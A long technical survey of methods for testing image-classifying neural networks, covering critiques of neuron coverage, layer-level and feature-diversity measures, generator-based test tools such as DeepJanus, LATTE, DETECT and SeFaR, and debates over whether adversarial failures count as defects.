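Pei and colleagues, who introduced the measure with DeepXplore, had some evidence for the first half of this. Neuron coverage distinguished test sets that line coverage could not, and DeepXplore changed its seeds more when it tried to increase neuron coverage. Later researchers found that adding adversarial images to an ordinary test set tends to raise coverage, but this is weak support because adding images of any kind cannot lower it.

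The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured coverage, and no threshold is obviously the right one. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) scaled each neuron's output to between 0 and 1 and measured the coverage of sets of 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 images on ResNet-56. At a threshold of 0, the images covered 95% of the neurons, leaving little for further tests to add. Coverage was 27% at a threshold of 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

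### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by making two existing attacks, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, pursue coverage as well as failure. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation that changes the answer, balancing its size against its effect. To either attack, the researchers added a penalty for uneven activity within a layer:

$$\lambda \sum_l D_{KL}\big(a_l(x')\,\|\,U\big).$$

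Here $a_l(x')$ is the pattern of neuron outputs in layer $l$, and $U$ is a pattern with all neurons equally active. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Reducing the penalty moves the outputs of less active neurons towards the average, which should bring more of them above the threshold.

The researchers produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each by varying the weight $\lambda$, the layer and the attack settings. They used four MNIST classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two driving networks. They calculated the correlation between a set's coverage and the share of its images that caused a failure, separately for each network, attack and threshold.

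Of the 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive (0.7 or higher), and 33 were negative. Most were weak, whether positive or negative, and the pattern varied by network. On ResNet-56, five of the six correlations at thresholds above zero were moderately positive, between 0.52 and 0.59. The results support the claim that coverage does not predict failures more strongly than the claim that it prevents them.

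Pursuing coverage nevertheless made the attacks less successful. They succeeded on an average of 65% of the images with $\lambda = 0$, 53% with $\lambda = 1$ and 35% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$. Almost any extra goal would cause part of this drop, because a search with two goals usually does worse on each. The penalty also did not always raise coverage. On one driving network, it lowered average coverage at the two highest thresholds.

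### Coverage and natural images

The same study measured naturalness with two scores designed for image generators. The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier confidently assigns a single label to each image and the labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals, and a lower value is better. Harel-Canada and colleagues left out MNIST because both scores are meant for natural photographs. Of 64 correlations on the other networks, only one strongly linked higher coverage to more natural images, and 44 linked it to less natural ones.

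FID is normally calculated on thousands of images, so its values for sets of 100 are noisy. Since all the sets were the same size, the comparison between them is still informative. Its result also fits Dola and colleagues' finding that images rejected by a validator often raised coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked whether the network gave a balanced mix of answers to each set. Higher coverage was strongly associated with better balance in only three of 64 cases. They found that some classes activate more neurons than others, so searching for higher coverage tends to push images towards those classes.

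### Coverage and robustness

A test set might still be valuable if retraining on it made the network more robust. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They retrained each one three times, adding images from a different attack each time, which gave 100 networks in all. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

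One measure of robustness in the study was the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change before the network's answer changes. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29. But the study measured coverage with the same ordinary test images on every network, so this result compares networks and does not show whether one test set is better than another for a given network.

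Their retraining results are more relevant. They measured how much each set of attack images had raised coverage, and how much the network's robustness changed after retraining on it. No coverage measure correlated positively with the improvement, and one correlated negatively on CIFAR-10. They retrained only 42 networks for MNIST and 33 for CIFAR-10, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

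Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They used DeepHunter to alter training images and divided the resulting failures into those that increased coverage and those that did not. They retrained networks on each group and compared the networks on 11 measures, including accuracy on altered images and confidence in wrong answers. None of the differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.079). The two groups may still differ in usefulness, but any benefit from coverage was too small or inconsistent for the experiment to detect.

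### Credit for the failures

Tools such as DeepXplore search for failures and coverage at the same time, so the many failures they find may not be due to coverage. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argue that the search for adversarial images is mainly responsible for finding them. In a preliminary study, they found such images throughout the space that coverage measures divide into regions, while natural images were sparse. If adversarial images are everywhere, a search for them will succeed in whichever region coverage directs it to.

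One can test this argument by switching off coverage and leaving the rest of the tool unchanged. When Pei and colleagues did this with DeepXplore on MNIST, the tool found more disagreements. Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that attacks were most successful without the coverage penalty. Yang and colleagues found that FGSM and PGD, which ignore coverage, produced significantly more failures than DeepHunter.

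Yang and colleagues also found that retraining on images from FGSM or PGD did not repair the failures found by DeepHunter, or vice versa. The earlier study they were replicating had attributed this to changes such as rotation and blur, which the gradient methods cannot use. But when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changing pixel values, retraining on images from FGSM or PGD still did not repair the failures it found. The two kinds of search apparently find different weaknesses, so a tester should not simply choose the tool that finds the most failures. This is not clear evidence that coverage guidance helps, however, because random changes made without it might find the same weaknesses as DeepHunter.

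### The defence: measuring whole layers

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that the older measures work badly but argue that this is because of how they were designed. Those measures reduce a neuron's continuous output to a few categories, such as active or inactive. They also mostly treat each neuron separately, even though the neurons in a layer work together.

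One experiment compared CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs with 10,000 noisy copies of 100 of them. On a ResNet-50, with a threshold of 0.75, the photographs raised neuron coverage 2.15 percentage points above the level reached by the training images. The noisy copies raised it by 2.52 points, and 100,000 noisy copies raised it by 4.54. Neuron coverage evidently depended more on the number of images than on their variety.

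Their replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread and how they vary together:

$$NLC = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \left|\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)\right|.$$

Here $m_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$. The covariance of two neurons is large and positive if their outputs rise together and negative if one rises as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. By this measure, the test photographs added 1.03, the 100,000 noisy copies 0.47 and the 10,000 noisy copies 0.05. Yuan and colleagues expected this order.

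They also used NLC and the older measures to guide a fuzzer, and compared the results with random changes:

| Guide | CIFAR-10, failures / outputs | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet, failures / outputs | ImageNet, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 186 | 6,448 / 10,000 | 132 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 177 | 3,309 / 4,157 | 99 |
| Outputs outside the training range | 8 / 10 | 415 | 5 / 6 | 368 |
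| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 168 | 9,975 / 10,000 | 99 |

NLC found by far the most failures, and its ImageNet failures included 732 different wrong labels, compared with 595 for random changes. This is the best evidence here that some form of coverage can guide a search well.

The random search also accepted every image, while the guided searches rejected images that had changed too much. This probably explains much of the difference in naturalness on ImageNet, where the searches guided by neuron coverage and NLC have the same FID. A fairer baseline would use the same limit and switch off only the coverage guidance. The limit was also generous, allowing up to 20% of the pixels to change completely or every pixel to change by up to 40% of its range. Nobody checked the labels, so the number of real errors among the 9,975 failures is unknown.

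### The re-examination of 2026

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argued that NLC does not qualify as a coverage measure. Two of the researchers, Kim and Yoo, had earlier helped to devise surprise adequacy, a rival approach that Yuan and colleagues had ranked below NLC. But the paper's main objections are mathematical, and readers can check them.

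A coverage score should never fall when a tester adds a test. Suppose two tests make a neuron output 10 and −10, which gives a variance of 100. If two more tests give 5 and −5, the variance of all four is only 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by updating the score only when it increases, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 10 and −10 gives a final score of 100, because the program ignores the other two tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives 25, which rises to 62.5 when the tester adds the other two.

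Kim and colleagues measured the effect by running the same test images in 20 different orders. The lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. These gaps are small compared with the score differences between the photographs and the noisy copies, but they could reverse a comparison between two similar test sets.

NLC also adds up the scores of all the layers, although outputs vary far more in some layers than in others. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total. They recommend scoring each layer separately. Because NLC has no maximum, a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

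Adding up covariances also loses information. Kim and colleagues compare two covariance matrices for three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first matrix, the middle neuron has a covariance of 1 with each outer neuron, and the outer neurons have a covariance of 0 with each other. In the second, the outer neurons have a covariance of 2 with each other and 0 with the middle one. The entries of both matrices add up to 16, so NLC treats them as equal. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread. The determinant is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. They acknowledge that using it would not solve the problems of order and falling scores.

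Their objection to the comparison with noisy copies is less convincing. They argue that 100 well-chosen images with added noise can produce nearly the same distribution of neuron outputs as the full test set, so the copies need not be less diverse in the outputs they produce. That may be true, but 10,000 pictures of the same 100 objects still leave out most of the content of the full test set. A tester who cares about content has good reason to prefer a measure that ranks the full test set higher.

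Kim and colleagues are more convincing when they distinguish coverage from the ability to find faults. Yuan and colleagues had added adversarial noise to 1,000 test images, too weak to change the network's answers, and assumed that this set should score lower on coverage than the full test set. Kim and colleagues made a similarly altered set and tried it on 101 networks with deliberately introduced training faults. The altered images exposed 46 of the faults and the ordinary ones 44. The difference is too small to show that the altered set is better, but nothing suggests that it is worse. Because most earlier studies had used only adversarial images, Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by how well they help testers find many kinds of known fault.

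### Diversity of image features

Aghababaeyan and colleagues measure the variety of the images without looking inside the network under test. They run each image through VGG16, record its features and scale each feature to between 0 and 1. If $V$ is the table of features, with one row per image, the geometric diversity of the set is

$$G = \det(VV^{\mathsf T}).$$

This is the square of the volume that the rows span. With two images and two features, rows of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ give a diversity of 1. Rows of $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$ point in nearly the same direction and give 0.01, and two identical rows give zero.

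To check that the score reflects how varied the images' content is, the researchers took sets of 100 images from one class and gradually replaced some of them with images from other classes. Geometric diversity rose steadily as the number of classes grew from one to ten. A measure based on file compression did not, and it took about an hour to compute for a single set.

They then drew 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and counted the clusters of mistakes that each set revealed. For one CIFAR-10 network and one MNIST network, the correlation between geometric diversity and the number of clusters ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Neuron coverage was less consistent, with correlations from −0.22 to 0.29. One of the other coverage measures, based on the most active neurons in each layer, did about as well as geometric diversity at some sizes but not at others.

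Geometric diversity is therefore the more reliable guide in this experiment, though a correlation of about 0.3 is modest. Part of that correlation may arise because the researchers used VGG16 features both to measure diversity and to cluster the mistakes. They did check whether sets covering more clusters of ordinary test images also revealed more clusters of mistakes, and found no positive relationship. Repeating the experiment with features from a different network would be a stronger check.

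An advantage of geometric diversity for altered inputs is that a thousand slightly noisy copies of one photograph score close to zero, because their feature vectors are nearly parallel. But a single pair of almost identical images pulls the score of the whole set towards zero, however varied the rest are, so a tester should remove near-copies first. The set also cannot contain more images than features, and scores are comparable only between sets of the same size.

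The measure does not distinguish valid images from invalid ones. Black frames, static and scrambled objects can all have unusual features, so adding a few of them to a set of ordinary dog pictures may raise its diversity score more than adding another breed would. The tester therefore has to remove invalid images before calculating the score.

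## Finding the variation that pixel changes leave untested

A set of altered images can have a high diversity score even if it shows nothing that was missing from the seed images. For example, if none of the seed images for a pedestrian detector shows a wheelchair user, blurring, darkening or rotating them will not add one.

Maryam and colleagues argue that raw input manipulation can only modify existing dataset images with known labels, so the tests stay near those images and much of the input space goes untested. Their argument depends on the claim that anything missing from these seed images will also be missing from the tests. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) add in *XMutant* that such methods produce no new functional inputs, because their changes are minimal and often imperceptible.

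### How far pixel changes reach

Gradient searches stay close to their seeds. Distances reported by Chen and colleagues in their study of DETECT, a tool that edits single features of an image, allow a rough comparison. They divide the $L_2$ distance between two images by the $L_2$ norm of an image whose values are all 1. If values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by the common limit of 8/255 gives a distance of 0.03 on this scale. When DETECT changed one feature of a face, car or dog enough to alter the network's answer, the average distances were 0.07 to 0.12. Mimicry, a rival tool that blends in features from an image of another class, gave averages of 0.25 to 0.28.

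The usual neighbourhood around a seed extends less than half as far from it as a typical change to one feature does, and about an eighth as far as a blend of two classes does. Unrelated photographs of different classes are probably even farther apart.

Other operators, such as DeepTest's enlargements and fog, change an image much more, although the XMutant paper counts DeepTest among the tools that make minimal changes. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much an image's content changes. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 produces about the same distance as adding glasses to a face, but it adds nothing to the scene.

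Pixel changes can alter several meaningful properties of a scene. Enlarging a photograph makes a pedestrian look nearer, and shifting it moves the pedestrian to the edge of the frame. A block over the legs hides them much as a parked car would. Stronger changes can alter more, but the label may no longer be correct, since a block that hides 95% of a person leaves almost nothing to detect. Pixel changes can't alter some properties at any strength. Rotation tilts the person and the street together, and it can't turn a front view into a side view because the photograph doesn't show the person's side.

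In principle, a long enough series of pixel changes can turn any image into any other. But if a search rewards only the network's failures, nothing steers it toward a picture of a wheelchair, and it will produce static much sooner.

The claim about where seeds come from describes what testers usually do. They can always take new photographs, though this is sometimes expensive. Mozumder and colleagues worked with pictures from an experimental NASA rover. Many were nearly identical consecutive frames, and few showed the situations in the safety requirements. A tester could make a million altered copies of such frames and still test only a few scenes.

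### Listing what is missing

A tester can find the gaps in a set of seeds by listing the properties that matter for the task. A simple table is enough to start with. Mozumder and colleagues' tool, SeFaR, uses trees of features. For example, the line `Type = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)` means a vehicle has at most one of these types, and the underscore leaves room for types nobody has listed yet.

1. Write down what the network must do. One of the rover's requirements is that if a pedestrian is in the path ahead, the network must label it as a pedestrian.
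2. List the properties of the scene that can vary without changing the correct answer, and the values they will take in service. Accident reports and people who know the site are better sources than the dataset, which has the very gaps that the tester is looking for.
3. Count the seeds that show each value. A vision-language model can tag them, as long as a person checks a sample.
4. Decide whether a pixel change can produce each value from the existing seeds.
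5. Look for values that have few seeds and no suitable pixel change.

Suppose the seeds for a pedestrian detector are 1,000 daytime photographs of a university campus. Part of the table might look like this:

| Property | Value expected in service | Seeds | Can a pixel change supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Edge of the frame | 210 | Yes, by shifting |
| Distance | Person only 30 pixels tall | 45 | Yes, by shrinking |
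| Sharpness | Motion blur | 2 | Yes |
| Light | Night, with headlights | 0 | Partly: darkening keeps the daytime shadows |
| Visibility | Legs behind a parked car | 12 | Partly: a block hides the legs but is not a car |
| Clothing | Dark coat | 160 | Partly: recolouring needs an outline of the coat |
| Direction | Side view | 340 | No |
| Posture | Bending, sitting or lying down | 4 | No |
| Type of person | Wheelchair user, small child | 0 | No |
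| Background | Snow, roadworks | 0 | No |
| Number of people | Crowd | 9 | No |

Side views need no further work because the seeds already include 340 of them. The serious gaps are unusual postures, wheelchair users, small children, snow, roadworks and crowds. The night row also needs work because darkening the images fills it only partly.

The table treats each property separately, but a network may fail only on a combination, such as a child in a dark coat at night. With eight properties of four values each, there are 448 pairs of values and 65,536 complete combinations. A tester can usually check which pairs the tests miss, but has to choose among the larger combinations by how likely or dangerous they are.

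### DeepJanus: bending the strokes of a digit

One way to test shapes that pixel changes miss is to edit a drawing of the input instead of its pixels. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes DeepJanus, a tool that does this with digits. It represents a digit as a set of curves, each with a start point, an end point and two control points. DeepJanus moves one of these points slightly to bend a stroke, then redraws the digit.

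DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar digits that the network reads differently, one correctly and one incorrectly. For each digit $m$, it calculates a margin $e(m)$, the network's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other. The margin is negative if the network is wrong. The search tries to minimise

$$f_2 = \begin{cases} e(m_1)\,e(m_2) & \text{if this is positive,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

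If the margins are 0.6 and 0.2, the value is 0.12. If further bending lowers the second margin to −0.1, the pair lies on opposite sides of the decision boundary and gets the best possible value, −1.

Another objective rewards pairs whose members are similar to each other but which are far from the pairs already in the tool's archive. On MNIST, the tool adds a new pair to the archive if its distance from the nearest stored pair is more than 4. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of those two pairs has the more similar members. This prevents the archive from filling with near-copies of one failure.

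Riccio and Tonella tried the tool on two digit classifiers with accuracies of 99.1% and 84.3%. The images that the stronger network misread were more often hard for people too. People recognised the intended digit in 69 of 90 of these images, compared with 82 of 90 for the weaker network.

They also used curves to represent roads in a driving simulator. The tool found 142 roads just beyond what a well-trained steering network could handle, and only one met the American design guidelines for how sharply a road may bend. For a poorly trained network, 56 of the 229 roads it found met the guidelines. Altering single camera images could not have produced this result, because it would not show whether the car leaves the road.

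Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with the pixel-level tool DLFuzz on handwritten digits, using the same seeds. They measured how far each tool's failures were from a digit in a computer font that resembles handwriting. For the stronger network, the average $L_2$ distance was 10.6 for DeepJanus and 9.9 for DLFuzz. For the weaker one, it was 10.3 and 10.0. They conclude that DeepJanus explores more of the frontier. But ordinary handwritten digits may already be about that far from the printed one, and without the seeds' own distances we can't tell how far either tool moved them. DeepJanus's distances did distinguish the two networks, while DLFuzz's did not.

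XMutant makes this kind of search more efficient. It calculates which parts of the digit most influence the network's answer and tends to move the control points near them. Chen and colleagues report that it found up to 125% more failures on digits than DeepJanus. In the same study, pixel methods guided by gradients produced only corrupted images. Human assessors accepted about 90% of XMutant's failures as valid, but judged that only about 70% kept their labels. Bending strokes is more likely than faint noise to turn one digit into another.

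These tools also need a good description of the domain. Curves describe handwritten digits well, but most of the house numbers DeepJanus produced were unusable, and nobody has an equally simple description of a street full of people.

### Sinvad and LATTE: steps through a latent space

Sinvad learns its description of the inputs by training a VAE on examples, then changes the seed's latent coordinates in small steps. It uses the tested network's outputs to guide the search towards a decision boundary. One latent step can alter a digit's slant, thickness and shape together, which no brightness or blur setting could do. The tool can also change which digit the image shows, as it did with most of the house numbers in the human study.

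LATTE uses the dataset to choose the direction of the step. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, start with a seed and pick an image from another class, which they call an anchor. They encode both images, divide the line between them into ten equal parts and move the seed up to five parts along it:

$$z' = z_{\text{seed}} + \frac{E}{10}\,(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}}), \qquad E \le 5.$$

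The tool then replaces each piece of the new latent code with the nearest entry in a learned list, which helps keep the image plausible, and decodes the result. It does this once for each anchor, whereas Mimicry and Sinvad repeatedly refine their images. The table shows the number of failures and the time in seconds for 10,000 tests.

| Network and dataset | Sinvad | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
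| LeNet-4, MNIST | 322 (12 s) | 2,451 (38 s) | 2,982 (9 s) |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 684 (14 s) | 4,287 (42 s) | 5,513 (10 s) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 815 (72 s) | 5,429 (198 s) | 6,284 (51 s) |

Duan and colleagues count any change in the network's answer as a failure, without confirming that it is an error. The tool deliberately moves the image up to halfway towards another class, so if the seed is a 5 and the anchor a 6, the halfway image may well be a 6. LATTE's images drifted least from their seeds, as measured in the features of another network, but this doesn't establish whether the labels were still correct. Duan and colleagues fairly describe the failures as unstable decisions rather than definite errors.

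LATTE is also limited to mixtures of what the dataset contains, because both the seeds and the anchors come from it.

### DETECT: one feature at a time

When a latent step changes several features at once, the tester cannot tell which one caused the failure. DETECT therefore uses StyleGAN, an image generator with 9,088 adjustable channels, many of which control a single visible property such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting.

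The tool generates a face and calculates how sensitive the score for "wearing glasses" is to each channel. It selects the channels in each layer that the score is most sensitive to, changes them one at a time and records which changes lower the score substantially. A vision-language model then uses the original image, the edited image and a map of the difference to assess whether the edit changed anything relevant to the task.

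The right behaviour depends on that judgement. Removing the glasses should change the answer, so the tool adjusts the edit until the answer only just changes and asks the vision-language model for the new correct label. Raising the eyebrows should have little effect. DETECT reports a robustness failure if an irrelevant change moves the score by more than a threshold:

$$|F_t(x') - F_t(x)| > \tau.$$

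Here $F_t$ is the network's raw score for the target answer. In the experiments, $\tau$ was 40% of the original score. If an eyebrow edit lowers a score from 5 to 2.9, the drop of 2.1 exceeds the threshold of 2 and counts as a failure, even though the answer is still correct. Counting such drops can reveal a shortcut before it causes an error, but the count is not comparable with counts of wrong answers.

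Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers that detect glasses, a ResNet-50 with 99.7% accuracy and a transformer called SWAG with 99.2%. Of the channels that strongly affected the ResNet-50, 65% were relevant to glasses, compared with 41% for SWAG. The ResNet-50 also reacted to eyebrow height and clothing, and SWAG to face width and lighting. Measuring accuracy or blurring whole photographs would not have revealed these differences.

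However, the features are not completely separate. Chen and colleagues cite a separation score of 0.75 for the channels they used, compared with 0.54 for the generator's other latent space. Of the 60 channels that strongly affected more than one face for SWAG, they list 39 as relevant and 56 as irrelevant, apparently because more than half were relevant in some faces and irrelevant in others. If an edit changes the glasses and slightly alters the eyebrows, the tool doesn't account for the eyebrows, so it may attribute to the glasses an effect that the eyebrows partly caused.

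Changing one channel is quick. DETECT took 1.3 seconds for each glasses test, while Mimicry took 97 seconds. The study did not include a pixel-level tool.

### SeFaR: editing by instruction

SeFaR can change almost anything a person can describe in words. The tester supplies a requirement, images for which the network meets it, and a tree of features that should not affect the answer. SeFaR instructs an image-editing diffusion model to change one feature, such as the vehicle in front, and leave the rest of the scene alone. If the network violates the requirement on the edited image, a vision-language model lists the differences between the original and the edited version. SeFaR groups similar descriptions and uses the most common ones to choose more specific edits for the next round.

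One requirement was that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in the same lane. For each feature, Mozumder and colleagues made ten edited versions of each of 100 images. The network broke the requirement in 39.7% of the images with a green vehicle, 11.3% of those with a blue one and 10.5% of those with a truck. It failed less often with green trucks (25.5%) than with green vehicles in general. A tester with an outline of the vehicle could have used pixel changes to recolour it, but not to turn it into a truck.

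When a network was required not to steer left from the leftmost lane, changing the lighting made it fail on 29.1% of images, changing a traffic-light pole on 26.7%, and changing both on 51.3%. Mozumder and colleagues take this as evidence that combined changes amplify the weakness. But if the two kinds of failure were independent, 48% of the images would fail from at least one of them, so the extra effect of combining the changes is small.

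Automatic checks found that 93.4% of the edited images still met the requirement's conditions. The driving network was trained on simulator images, so it may have reacted to traces of the editing model as well as to the new content. Those traces can't explain every failure, since background edits caused no failures for four of the driving requirements. A better check would have the editor reproduce each image without changing its content, then test whether the network's output changes.

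### Comparing the generators

The choice of generator greatly affects how many usable tests a search produces. In their 2025 benchmark, Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with a VAE, a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to generate images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones.

Each search began with a correctly classified image and made 25 variants of its latent coordinates. In every round it kept the ten variants closest to causing an error, combined them and added random changes, doubling their size whenever it made no progress. It stopped at the first error or after 250 rounds. The researchers tried a small and a large initial step, with 100 starting images for each generator and task. The table shows how many starting images led to a failure that people accepted as valid and that kept its label.

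| Task | VAE, small / large step | GAN, small / large step | Diffusion, small / large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| House numbers | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

The GAN did best on digits with the large step, and the diffusion model did best on photographs. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels. Most of the table is consistent with this finding, but for house numbers the diffusion model's usable failures fell from 15 to 4 with the larger step.

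Much of the VAE's poor result on photographs comes from its starting images. The classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears, so the search had few usable images to start from. The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, also had an advantage because it had already learned from a vast collection of images, while the VAE and the GAN learned only from the classifier's training set. The benchmark therefore partly compares training data as well as types of generator.

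Diffusion models generate images slowly. One ImageNet picture took 1.9 seconds, compared with 0.02 for the GAN and 0.01 for the VAE. With the large step, the diffusion search needed about 13 rounds to find a pizza failure, or roughly ten minutes if it made the pictures one at a time. The GAN needed 48 rounds but would have finished in 25 seconds. However, training the ImageNet GAN took 15 days, while adapting Stable Diffusion to teddy bears and pizzas took half an hour.

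HyNeA avoids much of this searching. It generates an image from random noise with a diffusion model, then attaches a small trainable network to the model. It uses gradients to adjust this network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. The objective also penalises pixel differences from the image it first generated. Weissl and colleagues report that HyNeA caused an error in every ImageNet test and ran the classifier an average of only 17 to 25 times per test, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. Each test still took 64 to 98 seconds because the tool calculates gradients through the whole diffusion process.

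In a study with 20 assessors, 79% of HyNeA's images kept their labels, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for GIFTbench, a diffusion-based search. The sample was small, with 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry and only four from GIFTbench. Weissl and colleagues also did not compare HyNeA with a pixel-level tool.

HyNeA, like PGD, is designed to keep its final images close to its starting images, so any new pose or background must come mostly from the random noise at the start.

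### Generators have gaps too

A generator trained on the same photographs as the network under test probably had no examples of wheelchair users either. It may produce useful new mixtures of familiar coats, streets and postures, but testers can't rely on it to fill the empty rows of the table. Chen and colleagues used StyleGAN models that had first been trained on larger collections, because training only on the network's own dataset limits the features a generator learns.

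Common methods for improving image quality can make the problem worse. DETECT uses truncation, which pulls each latent point towards the average image. Maryam and colleagues confine latent values to the range the generator usually produces. Both methods remove malformed images, but probably also some rare, valid ones.

The generator is also more likely to draw something badly if it was trained on few examples of it. It might give a wheelchair three large wheels, which makes the image a poor test of a pedestrian detector, and the tester may not notice the mistake in a small image. A few real photographs of a volunteer in a wheelchair may be cheaper and more reliable than a thousand generated ones.

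### New seeds first, then pixel changes

Generators and pixel changes supply different kinds of variation, so a tester can combine them by generating seeds for the empty rows and then applying blur, noise and changes in light. Mozumder and colleagues also generated starting images for the rover, but then edited the content of the scenes, not the pixel values. None of the studies of these tools measured whether new seeds and pixel changes together find more than either does alone. A tester can measure this with the following procedure, which uses wheelchair users as the example.

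1. Create about 300 candidate seeds. Take real photographs if possible. Otherwise, have an image editor replace the pedestrian in existing photographs, which keeps the camera angle and the street.
2. Ask two people to label each candidate without seeing the instruction that produced it. Keep those that both people recognise and consider realistic, and continue until there are 200.
3. Run the network on these new seeds before changing any pixels. Most test generators discard seeds that the network gets wrong, but here those errors are exactly what the tester is looking for.
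4. Check for traces of the generator. Use the same editor to replace pedestrians in 200 other photographs with ordinary pedestrians. If the network misses many of these too, the editing may be causing the errors.
5. Apply the same pixel changes, at the same strengths, to the new seeds and to the edited photographs of ordinary pedestrians. Check the labels again afterwards, because blur that leaves a walking adult recognisable may hide a child or a distant wheelchair.
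6. Compare the four error rates.

Suppose the detector misses 2% of ordinary pedestrians in clear pictures and 6% in blurred ones, but 10% of wheelchair users in clear pictures and 35% in blurred ones. Blur adds 4 percentage points to the miss rate for ordinary pedestrians and 25 for wheelchair users. A tester who only blurred the original seeds might conclude that blur has little effect on the detector, and one who only added clear pictures of wheelchair users would find the 10% miss rate but not the 35%.

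## Deciding what a failure means and what to do with it

Suppose a search algorithm adds computed speckle to a photograph of a stop sign, and the network classifies it as a speed-limit sign. People still see a stop sign, so the answer is wrong, but no camera would produce that speckle. Testers disagree about whether this is a defect and whether developers should spend time on it.

### What counts as a defect

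Riccio and Tonella treat such failures as mainly a security matter, because an attacker can compute the speckle deliberately. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues questioned how often attackers would do this. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need an altered input that people could not distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example.

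Attackers usually have easier options than subtly altering an input. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a thick border to get past software that recognises the broadcast, since viewers will tolerate either. A spammer can design an image from scratch. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind blows some down. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle change can help an attacker, for example by delaying discovery.

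An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences against small perturbations make this attack easier, because they raise the error rate on unaltered pictures. These defences can also fail against large, obvious changes. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background outside a narrow margin around the strokes, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, typically within six tries.

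These results count against testing only tiny perturbations. They don't count against security testing, which should include whatever an attacker would find cheapest.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, dissented on one point. Once attackers know how to produce an error, they can repeat it at will, so its rarity among all possible images hardly matters. He suggested that developers estimate how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by $a$ points and raises accuracy on attacked inputs by $r$ points. If attacks make up a share $p$ of all inputs, the defence improves overall accuracy when

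$$p\,r > (1-p)\,a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

A defence that lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 2 percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by 38 improves overall accuracy if more than 5% of inputs are attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended network beat the undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. Few cameras face attacks that often, although one successful attack may do far more harm than one ordinary error.

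Some recent work on testing considers neither attackers nor realism. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, present BayesWarp, which alters only the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer. They count any change from the network's answer on the seed as a failure of "decision stability", even if it isn't clearly an error. Duan and colleagues take the same position with LATTE, a tool that shares two researchers with BayesWarp. On this view, a network is too sensitive if it changes its answer when the meaning of the image has stayed the same, whatever the image looks like.

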